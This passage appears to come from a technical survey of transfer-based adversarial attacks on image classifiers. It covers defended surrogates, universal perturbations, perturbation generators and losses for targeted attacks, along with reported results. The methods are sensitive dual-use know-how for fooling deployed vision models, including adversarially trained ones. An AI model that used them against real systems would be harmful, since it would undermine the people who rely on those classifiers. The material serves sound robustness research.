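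Momentum and ILA both helped a lot on the fully trained surrogate. On the undertrained one, plain I-FGSM did as well as MI-FGSM, and ILA made the attack slightly worse. Momentum is supposed to carry an attack past poor local maxima in the surrogate's loss. Miller and Vosoughi measured less curvature in the loss of the undertrained networks, so perhaps there were few such maxima to get past. Guo and colleagues had seen something similar when they retrained their VGG-19 without ReLUs and found that its examples transferred best partway through retraining.

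Miller and Vosoughi chose the best copy by looking at results on the target models, which a real attacker can't do. But the same copy was best for every target model with all the attacks except TAP, so an attacker could find it by attacking other networks of their own.

The effect was weaker on ImageNet. With MI-FGSM, undertraining a ResNet-18 lowered a GoogLeNet's accuracy under attack from 24.1% to 18.3%, and undertraining a DenseNet-121 lowered it from 30.7% to 18.2%. MobileNetV2 gained almost nothing from undertraining and was a worse surrogate against some models. It was the only one of the five whose curvature didn't dip partway through training. Undertraining made no difference when both surrogate and target were adversarially trained well enough to resist iterative attacks.

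Researchers who test defences often assume that the worst case is a surrogate with the target's own architecture and training procedure. Miller and Vosoughi say that an undertrained surrogate can produce stronger attacks, even if its architecture differs from the target's. Their ImageNet results only weakly support the claim about architecture. An undertrained surrogate with a different architecture beat a fully trained one with the target's architecture on only one of the five target models, SENet-18, and that surrogate was ResNet-18, which has a similar architecture.

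### A little adversarial training

Adversarial training offers a more gradual way to change a surrogate. A network becomes more robust as the perturbation budget of its training examples increases, and a budget of zero is ordinary training. Springer and colleagues reported in 2021 that slightly robust networks, trained with small budgets, produced examples that transferred better than those from ordinary or strongly robust networks.

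Making the surrogate slightly more robust evidently helps adversarial examples transfer, but making it too robust hurts. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, which appeared at a security conference in 2024, attributes this to two opposing effects. Greater robustness smooths the surrogate's loss, which helps transfer, but also makes its gradients less similar to the target model's.

Distribution-relevant attacks, or DRA (2022), fine-tune the surrogate so that its gradient lines up with the direction in which images of a class become more or less typical of the training data. An attack on this surrogate pushes an image away from the examples of its class in any similar training set. If the fine-tuning works, the attack's direction depends more on the data, which the surrogate and the target model have in common, and less on the surrogate's own boundary.

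All three ideas take more compute than SGM or BPA because the attacker has to train or fine-tune a network. But the attacker does this only once, and any gradient-based attack can then use the resulting network with no extra compute per image.

### Matching the surrogate to the defence

Most tests of transfer attacks on defended models have used ordinary surrogates. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what happens when the attacker can pick a defended surrogate instead. They ran nine attacks, with 181 models in all. The targets were 12 undefended and 66 defended models on CIFAR-10, and 68 and 17 on ImageNet. Their defended surrogates were the weakest, the median and the strongest of the defended models they had collected, and the table uses the median one. It gives the rise in the target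 models' error rate above their errors on clean images, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks:

| Dataset and surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, defended | 8.2 | 4.2 |

The attacker does better by matching the defender's choice. Neither side necessarily knows what the other has chosen, so Fenaux and colleagues treated the problem as a game, in which the attacker tries to raise the target model's error rate and the defender tries to keep it down. For VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, which combines variance tuning with Nesterov's look-ahead, the error rates were:

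| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target (%) | Defended target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6 | 15.7 |
| Defended | 29.8 | 29.5 |

If the attacker uses an undefended surrogate, the defender does better to defend. The attacker then does better to switch to a defended surrogate, which raises the error rate from 15.7% to 29.5%. The game's equilibrium is therefore a defended target and a defended surrogate, since neither side can do better by changing its own choice.

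Fenaux and colleagues then let the attacker choose the attack as well, and compared this with a game in which the surrogate had to be undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best option with an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points of error, while the best with a defended surrogate added 17.19, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, allowing defended surrogates made the expected loss 2.15 times as large. These multiples are large partly because the starting figures are small. Total error, including errors on clean images, rose from 16.9% to 29.5% for the defended CIFAR-10 models and from about 32% to 36% for the ImageNet models when the attacker could use a defended surrogate. The defences still stopped most of the attacks, but earlier tests had considerably overstated their strength.

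Hiding the defender's choice matters much less. On CIFAR-10, announcing it made no difference in the full game. On ImageNet, a defender that hides its choice would do best to leave its model undefended 11.73% of the time, so that the attacker can't predict its choice. This would save 0.18 points of accuracy.

Fenaux and colleagues used ten defended CIFAR-10 models, ranging in robustness, as surrogates to attack other defended models, and found no reliable link between a surrogate's robustness and its success. This doesn't contradict Springer and colleagues, because the surrogates and targets were different. Even the least robust of the ten surrogates came from a public collection of defences, so it was probably more robust than the lightly adversarially trained surrogates Springer and colleagues used in 2021.

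The conflict with Jiang and Chen's ImageNet experiment is sharper. Their robust ResNet-50 fooled ordinary models far more often than an ordinary ResNet-50 did, but in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, defended surrogates did much worse than undefended ones against ordinary ImageNet models. The most likely reason is the perturbation budget, which was 16 in Jiang and Chen's experiment and 4 in Fenaux and colleagues' tests. A robust network is designed to resist small changes, so a perturbation made on one may need a larger budget to have much effect on any model. The two groups also used different attacks and different robust models, and neither varied the budget to test this explanation.

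LGV was an exception to the rule about matching. On CIFAR-10, its examples from the median defended surrogate raised the error rate of undefended models to 91.9%, while no other attack from that surrogate exceeded 30%. Fenaux and colleagues think LGV's extra training of the surrogate removes the effect of the adversarial training. LGV's examples were correspondingly weak against defended models, with an error rate of 18.7%, compared with 29.5% for VNI-FGSM from the same surrogate.

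## Perturbations learned once and used on many images

Even with a better surrogate, the attacker still has to compute new gradients for each image. From 2016, researchers looked for ways to do the optimisation once and reuse the result. That result could be a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern that the attacker adds unchanged to any image, or a generator, which is a neural network that produces a perturbation for each image in one forward pass.

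| Approach | What the attacker prepares | Work for each new image |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising each image | A surrogate | Ten to several thousand gradients |
| Universal perturbation | One pattern | One addition |
| Generator | A trained network | One forward pass, no gradients |

Most of this research reports a fooling rate, here meaning the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) found that Gaussian noise with a budget of 10 changed 17% to 24% of the labels given by three ImageNet CNNs, so a fooling rate of 30% would be only modestly better than random noise.

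### One pattern for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern $v$ that changes the surrogate's label on at least a share $\rho$ of all natural images:

$$\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad P\left(f_s(x+v) \neq f_s(x)\right) \ge \rho$$

They built it up from a set of training images:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ and check whether $v$ already changes its label. If it does, move on.
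3. If not, find the smallest extra perturbation $\Delta v_i$ that pushes $x_i + v$ across the surrogate's decision boundary.
4. Add $\Delta v_i$ to $v$ and clip every entry to the budget.
5. Go through the set repeatedly until $v$ changes enough labels.

Suppose images have two pixel values and the budget is 10. The first image needs a change of (6, 0), and the second then needs a further (5, 3). Clipping reduces the sum, (11, 3), to (10, 3). The second image may then fall just short of the boundary, and the extra change may have moved the first one back across it, so a single pass usually isn't enough.

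The group used 10,000 training images and a budget of 10, then measured fooling rates on 50,000 other images. Each row of the table is one surrogate, and the diagonal entry is the fooling rate on that surrogate itself.

| Surrogate (%) | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| VGG-16 | 56.5 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
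| ResNet-152 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 |

Patterns made on the two VGG networks transferred best, even to other architectures. The method also needs little data. A pattern made on GoogLeNet with only 500 training images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, fooled that network on more than 30% of new images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that one pattern works on so many images because the decision boundaries near different images have similar orientations. They computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for many images and found that most of these perturbations lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random perturbation from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace fooled the network on about 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same size from the full space. They computed the subspace from a single network, so this explains transfer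 between images but not between models.

### Training a generator

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, and Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained neural networks to produce perturbations. The second group's method, GAP, trains a generator $G$ against a surrogate whose weights stay fixed:

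1. Feed a training image $x$ to the generator, which outputs a pattern $G(x)$ of the same size.
2. Scale the whole pattern to fit the budget, $\delta = G(x) \cdot \min\left(1,\ \varepsilon / \|G(x)\|_\infty\right)$.
3. Add $\delta$ to the image and clip the result to the valid range of pixel values.
4. Feed this to the surrogate and compute the loss.
5. Backpropagate through the surrogate to the generator, and update only the generator's weights.

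The generator is trained to minimise $-\log J(x + \delta, y)$, where $J$ is the cross-entropy loss. The logarithm divides the gradient of $J$ by $J$. If the surrogate is still confident in the right label and $J = 0.1$, the gradient becomes ten times as large, while at $J = 5$ it shrinks to a fifth. Taking the logarithm separately for each image therefore makes training focus on the images that don't yet fool the surrogate. To get a universal perturbation, the attacker feeds the generator one fixed random pattern instead of the images.

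With a budget of 10, a generator that took each image as input fooled Inception v3 98.3% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the universal version. On VGG-16, the universal version did slightly better, at 83.7% against 80.8%. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that their image-dependent generator converged on simple patterns that changed most labels, so it may have learned something close to a universal perturbation.

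These results are all on the surrogate itself. Poursaeed and colleagues tested transfer only for universal perturbations under a different size limit. Patterns made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 52.2% of images, and training against VGG-16 and VGG-19 together raised this to only 54.1%. The two VGG networks are closely related, so the second probably added little variety.

### Comparing with the clean image

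Naseer and colleagues' cross-domain attack, CDA, changed how the generator meets the budget and what it learns from. Their generator outputs a whole image, and each pixel is then clipped separately:

$$x^{adv} = \min\left(x + \varepsilon,\ \max(G(x),\ x - \varepsilon)\right)$$

If a generator outputs a change of 40 at one pixel and 10 at the rest, GAP's scaling under a budget of 10 reduces these changes to 10 and 2.5. Clipping leaves a change of 10 at every pixel, so it uses more of the budget.

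Their relativistic loss compares the surrogate's logits on the perturbed image, $a'$, with those on the clean image, $a$. Training maximises

$$-\log\left(\text{softmax}(a' - a)_y\right)$$

These two invented cases each have two classes, with the true class listed first. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes down the true class's logit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Clean logits | Perturbed logits | Cross-entropy | Relativistic loss |
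|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | (7, 4) | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| (3, 2) | (1, 3) | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The surrogate still classifies the first image correctly and already misclassifies the second, but ordinary cross-entropy puts almost all the weight on the second. Averaging losses over several surrogates has the same problem.

Naseer and colleagues attributed the benefit to larger gradients and to a "contrastive" signal that doesn't depend on the kind of image. They trained the generator with Adam, which largely cancels out the overall size of gradients, so the more even weighting of images seems a likelier reason. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training images, the loss raised fooling rates on four other CNNs by 7 to 9 percentage points.

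They also compared the generator with attacks that optimise each image, using Inception v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and 1,000 images:

| Attack | Inception v4 (%) | ResNet-152 (%) | Three adversarially trained models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI and DI with momentum | 75.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 to 47.1 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 99.7 | 98.9 | 64.8 to 74.6 |
| The same, with its output blurred | 98.5 | 93.6 | 75.9 to 85.2 |

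The generator won by a wide margin, though a smaller one than the paper claims. The paper describes its gains of 46.6% on ordinary models and 86.5% on adversarially trained ones as "absolute", but they are relative increases, and the actual differences are about 32 and 38 percentage points. On a larger set of 5,000 images, the blurred version raised the error rates of the adversarially trained models by 43 to 48 points. This increase is a stricter measure because it leaves out images the models would have misclassified anyway.

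Longer training made the generator better at fooling an ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 but worse at fooling the adversarially trained version. Naseer and colleagues therefore stopped training early for defended targets, but an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended can't tell when to stop.

### Separating the features

GAP and CDA both depend on the surrogate's final answer. Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, kept the same kind of generator but trained it to move the surrogate's features at one middle layer:

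$$\max_G \ \|h(x^{adv}) - h(x)\|_2^2$$

The objective is the unweighted feature distance that earlier attacks maximised for individual images, and it needs no labels. The layer was chosen by trying about five blocks in each surrogate, and the best choice didn't depend on the target model.

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* trained generators on ImageNet against each of five CNNs, with a perturbation budget of 10. The average fooling rate on the other four networks was 86.8% for its method, LTP, compared with 76.5% for CDA and 73.5% for GAP. The supplement also directly measures how similar the middle layers of different networks are. The scores were typically above 0.75, where 1 is the maximum, which supports the argument that perturbations transfer because networks share features.

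### What a generator costs

A trained generator is very fast; Poursaeed and colleagues' generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image on a 2017 graphics card. Training takes far more computation. Naseer and colleagues trained theirs with ten passes over about 80,000 paintings, which takes some 800,000 gradients through the surrogate, plus the generator's own computation. With that many gradients, an attacker could run ten-step MI-FGSM on 80,000 images, or PGN, which needs 400 gradients per image, on 2,000.

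For the usual test of 1,000 images, then, a generator takes far more computation than MI-FGSM and at least twice as much as PGN. It is worth training when the attacker has a great many images or has to perturb them as they arrive. The attacker also has to train a new generator for each surrogate, and often for each target class, as in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021). Training needs relatively little data, though. Nakka and Salzmann found that all three methods stopped improving much after about 5,000 ImageNet images.

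### Transfer to models trained on other data

When the same perturbation fools two ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, this could be because both were trained on the same photographs and labels. Researchers can test this with a surrogate trained on other data.

Naseer and colleagues report in their abstract that generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images fool ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time. The results near 99% come from surrogates trained on ImageNet, so only the generator's training images came from elsewhere. A stronger test of transfer across domains used ChexNet as the surrogate, a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. With a perturbation budget of 10, generators trained against it had fooling rates of 21% to 48% on three ImageNet models, compared with 17% to 24% for noise. The rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's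 conclusion are for a budget of 32, at which noise alone changes 40% to 61% of labels.

Nakka and Salzmann later tested more combinations, so the effect of the surrogate's training data can be separated from the effect of the generator's. Every surrogate below is a DenseNet-121, and the figures are average fooling rates on four ImageNet models with other architectures, at a budget of 10.

| Surrogate trained on | Generator trained on | GAP (%) | CDA (%) | LTP (%) |
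|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 80.1 | 81.3 | 94.9 |
| ImageNet | Paintings | 73.2 | 73.0 | 88.7 |
| ImageNet | Chest X-rays | 37.9 | 36.3 | 50.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Paintings | 66.6 | 58.1 | 68.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Chest X-rays | 37.6 | 36.0 | 59.2 |

The generator's training images mattered more than the surrogate's. When trained on X-rays, GAP and CDA did equally badly against either surrogate. When trained on paintings, GAP fooled the ImageNet models two thirds of the time, even though its surrogate was built for X-rays. The number of images doesn't explain the difference, because cutting the paintings from 80,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference to GAP or LTP.

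So perturbations can transfer between models that have no classes in common. Experiments on ImageNet models alone could not have shown this. The perturbations presumably disturb something more general, such as how networks respond to texture. However, medical-image networks often start from weights trained on ImageNet, and if ChexNet did, the surrogate isn't independent of ImageNet.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, tested transfer in the opposite direction. Their method, BIA, trains a generator on ImageNet against an ImageNet surrogate, then uses it to attack classifiers for other datasets. Training minimises the cosine similarity between the features of clean and perturbed images at a middle layer. One variant, random normalisation, varies the brightness and contrast of the training images because these differ between datasets. Another averages the layer's feature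 maps and gives more weight to positions where the average is high, which reduces the influence of a few maps that respond to the wrong part of the image.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10, the target models had these average accuracies under attack (lower means a stronger attack):

| Attack | Seven ImageNet models, including the surrogate (%) | Models for four other datasets (%) |
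|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| DI with momentum, 100 steps per image | 18.6 | 71.6 |
| SSP, a feature attack on each image | 27.7 | 67.2 |
| CDA | 32.0 | 66.0 |
| BIA | 24.9 | 59.9 |
| BIA with random normalisation | 17.9 | 57.3 |

DI with momentum beat SSP, CDA and plain BIA on ImageNet but was the weakest attack on the other datasets, so success across architectures is a poor predictor of success across datasets. DI raises the loss for ImageNet's classes, which have little relevance to a picture of a house number. SSP also optimises each image but did better than DI outside ImageNet, which suggests that part of BIA's advantage comes from attacking features.

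The four other datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). Plain BIA cut accuracy from 93.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.0% to 90.4% on SVHN.

Zhang and colleagues had much more success against classifiers that distinguish species of bird, models of car and types of aircraft. Averaged over four surrogates, BIA with weighted positions cut their accuracy from 90.9% to 36.4%, while SSP cut it to 62.3%. Classifiers for such small, specialised datasets usually start from ImageNet weights. If these did, they were partly trained on the same data as the surrogates, and their large losses in accuracy are weaker evidence about transfer to unrelated models than the small loss on SVHN.

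## Making the target model give a chosen wrong answer

Most of the attacks so far succeed if the model gives any wrong label. Targeted attacks, which require a chosen wrong label, are much harder on unseen models. Liu and colleagues' early attempts with a single surrogate succeeded at most 4% of the time.

### Leaving one class and reaching another

An adversarial example can make a model misclassify an image without making it give the target class. Suppose an unseen model's logits are 10 for the true class, 7 for a related class and 1 for the target class. A perturbation that lowers the true class by 4 and raises the target class by 5 changes them to 6, 7 and 6. The model then gives the related class, which counts as a success for an untargeted attack but a failure for a targeted one. Inkawhich and colleagues found a similar gap on ImageNet. When they used a momentum-based attack to make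 targeted examples on a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 misclassified 44.3% of them but gave the target class for only 2.9%.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) describes an untargeted attack as a targeted attack on the easiest label. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) measured how much the choice of label matters. They ranked the classes by how likely each was for the clean image, then targeted classes at different ranks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the success rate fell from 89.9% for the second-ranked class to 25.1% for the thousandth.

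Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, added that targeted attacks need a different kind of search from untargeted ones. A targeted attack has to find a low point of the loss for one class, so it needs to keep correcting its direction, while an untargeted attack can keep moving in roughly one direction once it has crossed the decision boundary.

### The fading gradient

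Targeted attacks usually minimise the cross-entropy loss on the target class. With $z_j$ as the logit of class $j$ and $p_t$ as the probability of the target class,

$$J = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

The gradient shrinks as the surrogate becomes more confident in the target class. The table compares it with the gradient of the logit loss, $J = -z_t$, which leaves out the logarithm of the sum:

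| Probability of the target class | Cross-entropy gradient | Logit loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −1 |

Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both blamed this fading for the poor results of cross-entropy. The argument has a gap, though, because neither I-FGSM nor standard MI-FGSM depends on the overall size of a gradient. The full gradient at the pixels is

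$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p_t)\left[\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\,\nabla_x z_j\right]$$

The factor $1-p_t$ shrinks every entry equally, so it makes no difference to either attack. The attacks differ only in the bracket, where cross-entropy raises the target class and lowers its rivals, especially those the surrogate scores highest.

Suppose brightening a pixel raises the surrogate's logit for the target class at a rate of 0.3 and its logit for the only serious rival class at 0.5. An attack using cross-entropy darkens the pixel, while one using the logit loss brightens it. If the target model's strongest rival is a different class, darkening the pixel moves the attack in the wrong direction for no benefit.

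The gradient's size can still matter in practice. If the code adds raw gradients to the momentum, late gradients count for very little. Also, once the target class's logit exceeds the log-sum-exp of the other logits by about 17, single-precision arithmetic rounds $p_t$ to exactly 1, and the target class's own term disappears from the gradient.

### The Poincaré distance and a push away from the true class

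Li and colleagues objected to the way MI-FGSM rescales its gradients. Rescaling gives every step equal weight, however weak its gradient was, so the accumulated gradients come to dominate and the last few steps point in almost the same direction, a problem they called noise curing. Their attack adds gradients to the momentum without rescaling them, and replaces cross-entropy with a loss whose gradient grows as the example approaches the target class.

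That loss is the Poincaré distance, which comes from a geometry in which distances inside a ball become larger near its surface:

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|_2^2}{(1-\|u\|_2^2)(1-\|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The point $v$ has 0.9999, rather than 1, for the target class and zeros elsewhere, because a point exactly on the surface would be infinitely far away.

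If $u$ lies on the line from the centre of the ball to $v$, at a distance $s$ from the centre, the gradient has size $2/(1-s^2)$, which is 2.7 at $s = 0.5$, 10.5 at 0.9 and about 100 at 0.99. ImageNet examples probably never get that far from the centre. If the target class's logit is 20 and the other 999 have an average size of 1, its share of the total is 20/1,019, or about 2%, and the gradient is still close to 2. The loss then behaves more like the plain logit loss than its geometry suggests. This fits Li and colleagues' measurements, in which the gradient grew only mildly over 20 steps.

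They also noticed that many targeted examples stayed close to their true class. A second term, the triplet loss, penalises this:

$$L_{trip} = \left[D(l, y^t) - D(l, y) + \gamma\right]_+, \qquad D(l, y) = 1 - \frac{|l \cdot y|}{\|l\|_2\,\|y\|_2}$$

where $l$ is the list of logits, each label stands for a list with a single 1 in it, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The penalty stops once the logits are closer in angle to the target class than to the true class by a margin $\gamma$.

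Li and colleagues attacked five of six ordinary CNNs together, using 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 16, and tested the examples on the sixth. The average targeted success rate rose from 29.1% for DI to 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with both the Poincaré distance and the triplet loss (Po+Trip).

Targeted attacks almost always failed against adversarially trained models unless they used TI. Against one such model, an Inception v3, Po+Trip had a success rate of 1.2% with DI and 18.1% with TI. Reaching 18.1% took eight surrogates, two of them adversarially trained.

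### Imitating the target class's features

In 2019, Inkawhich and colleagues introduced an activation attack that moved an image's mid-layer features towards those of one photograph from the target class. It depended on a good choice of photograph, and it rarely worked on ImageNet.

Their feature distribution attack of 2020 replaced the photograph with a model of the whole class. For each target class, they trained a small binary classifier that takes the surrogate's features at one layer and estimates the probability that they came from that class. With $h$ for the surrogate up to that layer, the best version of the attack looks for

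$$\max_\delta\ p\left(y^t \mid h(x+\delta)\right) + \eta\,\frac{\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|_2}{\|h(x)\|_2}$$

The first term of the attack's objective makes the image's features look typical of the target class, and the second moves them away from their original values. The experiments used a classifier trained for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a perturbation budget of 16. The results include only images that both the surrogate and target models had classified correctly.

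| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 (%) | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (%) | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| First term only | 18.1 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| Both terms | 30.9 | 24.3 | 15.9 |

The second term helped surprisingly much, given that Inkawhich and colleagues set its weight $\eta$ to one millionth. A fading gradient could also explain this. Once the small classifier is nearly certain of the target class, its gradient almost vanishes, so even a tiny extra term can determine the signs of the combined gradient.

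As with untargeted feature attacks, middle layers worked best, and the best layer depended on the surrogate, not the target model. Success also varied widely between surrogates. In an earlier ten-class test, the average success rate was 34% with the best layer of a DenseNet-121 but only 2.3% with the best layer of a VGG-19.

The group's follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), used several layers at once and reported success rates two to three times those of earlier feature attacks. Its advantage also held when the surrogate and target model shared no training data. But the attacker still needed a large labelled dataset and a new set of classifiers for every target class.

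### Stopping too soon

Zhao and colleagues thought this added complexity was largely unnecessary. Most earlier tests had stopped targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer, while the attacks were still improving. That limit was carried over from untargeted attacks, which converge quickly.

They ran three losses for up to 300 steps on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16. Every attack also used TI, momentum and DI. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the targeted success rates were:

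| Loss | DenseNet-121, 20 steps (%) | DenseNet-121, 100 steps (%) | DenseNet-121, 300 steps (%) | VGG-16, 300 steps (%) | Inception v3, 300 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 | 30.4 | 4.1 |
| Po+Trip | 26.7 | 53.0 | 54.7 | 34.4 | 5.9 |
| Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 9.4 |

The three losses look nearly equivalent on DenseNet-121 at 20 steps, but at 300 steps the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 30 points. A 300-step attack took about three seconds per image.

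Stopping an attack early could also reverse the ranking of loss functions. When Zhao and colleagues attacked several related CNNs together, Po+Trip had a higher success rate than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%) but a lower one after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%). They suggested that Po+Trip's growing gradients made the attack overshoot. The choice of target class could change the ranking too. Cross-entropy was the best of the three losses when the target was the second-ranked class, but for the thousandth-ranked class the logit loss succeeded 52.8% of the time, about twice as often as cross-entropy.

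Extra steps weren't enough for targeted transfer without varied inputs. DI alone produced substantial transfer, while TI or momentum alone made little difference. Success rates also stayed low with some surrogates. With VGG-16, the logit loss reached 11.2% on ResNet-50 after 300 steps, and with Inception v3 it never exceeded 5.3% on any of three other models.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits during these long attacks. With cross-entropy and Po+Trip, the gap between the target class's logit and those of other classes grew quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off. With the logit loss it kept growing, and examples with larger gaps transferred better. The logit loss also raised the logits of some other classes considerably, because it doesn't penalize them.

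The remedy proposed there is to go back to cross-entropy but calibrate the logits first, for instance by dividing them all by a constant. If the target class's logit is 10 higher than the only other large one, then $1-p_t$ is about 0.00005. Dividing the logits by 5 cuts the gap to 2 and raises $1-p_t$ to 0.12. The division also spreads the weight more evenly over the other classes, which would help even an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient. The best calibration varied with the surrogate, so *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) used one based on a Gaussian distribution instead.

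Zhao and colleagues also tried the Carlini and Wagner loss, which directly rewards a gap between the target class and the highest-scoring other class. It did consistently worse than the logit loss, so a large gap probably doesn't fully explain the logit loss's success.

### Generators that learn a class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, and put far more computation into each target class. Their method, TTP, trains a generator like CDA's, but the loss compares perturbed images with about 1,300 real photographs of the target class. If $P'$ is the surrogate's output for a perturbed image, turned into probabilities, and $Q$ is its output for a real photograph, the main loss is

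$$L = D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P')$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. An invented case shows how this differs from cross-entropy. The surrogate gives a real photograph of a fire engine probabilities of 0.80 for fire engine, 0.15 for tow truck and 0.05 for everything else.

| Output for a perturbed image | Cross-entropy | TTP's main loss |
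|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |

Cross-entropy favours the more confident output, while TTP favours the one closer to the model's output for a real fire engine, which includes a small probability for "tow truck". Of TTP's two further terms, one makes the same comparison on rotated, cropped or recoloured copies, and the other matches the similarities between images within a batch.

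Naseer and colleagues argued that TTP transfers because it doesn't rely on class boundaries, which vary between models. It is fully independent of them only when the surrogate learned its features without labels. With an ordinary ImageNet surrogate, TTP matches the surrogate's 1,000 class scores.

With a VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTP produced the target class on a WideResNet 32.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for CDA and 2.0% for Po+Trip. Po+Trip's short runs may explain some of its gap with TTP, but probably not most of it, because the logit attack did badly from a VGG-16 even after 300 steps.

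Zhao and colleagues compared the logit attack with TTP using ResNets as surrogates, which suit the logit attack much better:

| Budget | Surrogates | TTP on DenseNet-121 / VGG-16 (%) | Logit attack on DenseNet-121 / VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | One ResNet-50 | 79.6 / 78.6 | 75.9 / 72.5 |
| 16 | Four ResNets | 92.9 / 89.6 | 99.4 / 97.7 |
| 8 | One ResNet-50 | 37.5 / 46.7 | 44.5 / 46.8 |
| 8 | Four ResNets | 63.2 / 66.2 | 92.6 / 87.0 |

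The paper's claim that a simple loss beats resource-intensive methods is therefore true in most of these tests, but not with one surrogate at the usual budget. Zhao and colleagues suggested that TTP does badly at a budget of 8 because it draws recognisable patterns of the target class, which need larger perturbations. Their loss also beat the multi-layer feature attack, by 84.1% to 65.8% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but only on images made from random noise with no limit on the perturbation.

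Training a TTP generator for one target class takes about two million gradients, because it makes 20 passes over 50,000 images and also processes an altered copy of each. The logit attack could perturb more than 6,000 images with the same number of gradients. A single generator can cover several classes, but *Two Heads Are Better Than One* notes that it gets weaker as the number of classes rises.

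M3D (2023), short for minimising maximum model discrepancy, changed the setup by training one generator against two surrogate networks and penalising disagreement between them. The method is based on a limit on how badly an attack can do on an unseen model, which depends on the attack's error on the surrogates and the largest disagreement between them. Suppose the surrogates give the target class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for one perturbation, and 0.6 and 0.6 for another. The average is the same, but the second perturbation is more likely to fool a third network because its success doesn't depend on the quirks of one network.

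### Varied views and mixed features

Because DI had improved targeted attacks so much, other groups tried more drastic ways of varying the input. Object-based diverse inputs, or ODI (2022), pastes the current adversarial example onto a randomly chosen 3D object and renders it from a random viewpoint, with random lighting and a noisy background. The attack then computes its gradient through the rendered image. A perturbation that still produces the target class when wrapped around an object can't depend on the exact position of its pixels.

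*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) drew on universal perturbations, which work on many images because their pattern dominates the image beneath. Its attack, SU, seeks a perturbation that is universal across regions of a single image. At each step it takes the whole image and a random crop, minimises the cross-entropy loss on both, and rewards similarity between their features. The paper reported an average gain of 6% over ODI, and SU took 2.3 seconds per image compared with ODI's 2.6.

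SU added little when it used the logit loss. According to the paper, this is because the logit can grow without limit, while the similarity of two sets of features can't exceed 1. A possible gain of 0.3 in similarity would have little effect on an attack that can gain 20 by raising the logit.

Clean feature mixup, or CFM (2023), works inside the surrogate. As the adversarial example passes through the network, CFM blends its features with stored features of unperturbed images. In outline, a layer passes on

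$$(1-a)\,h(x^{adv}) + a\,h(x')$$

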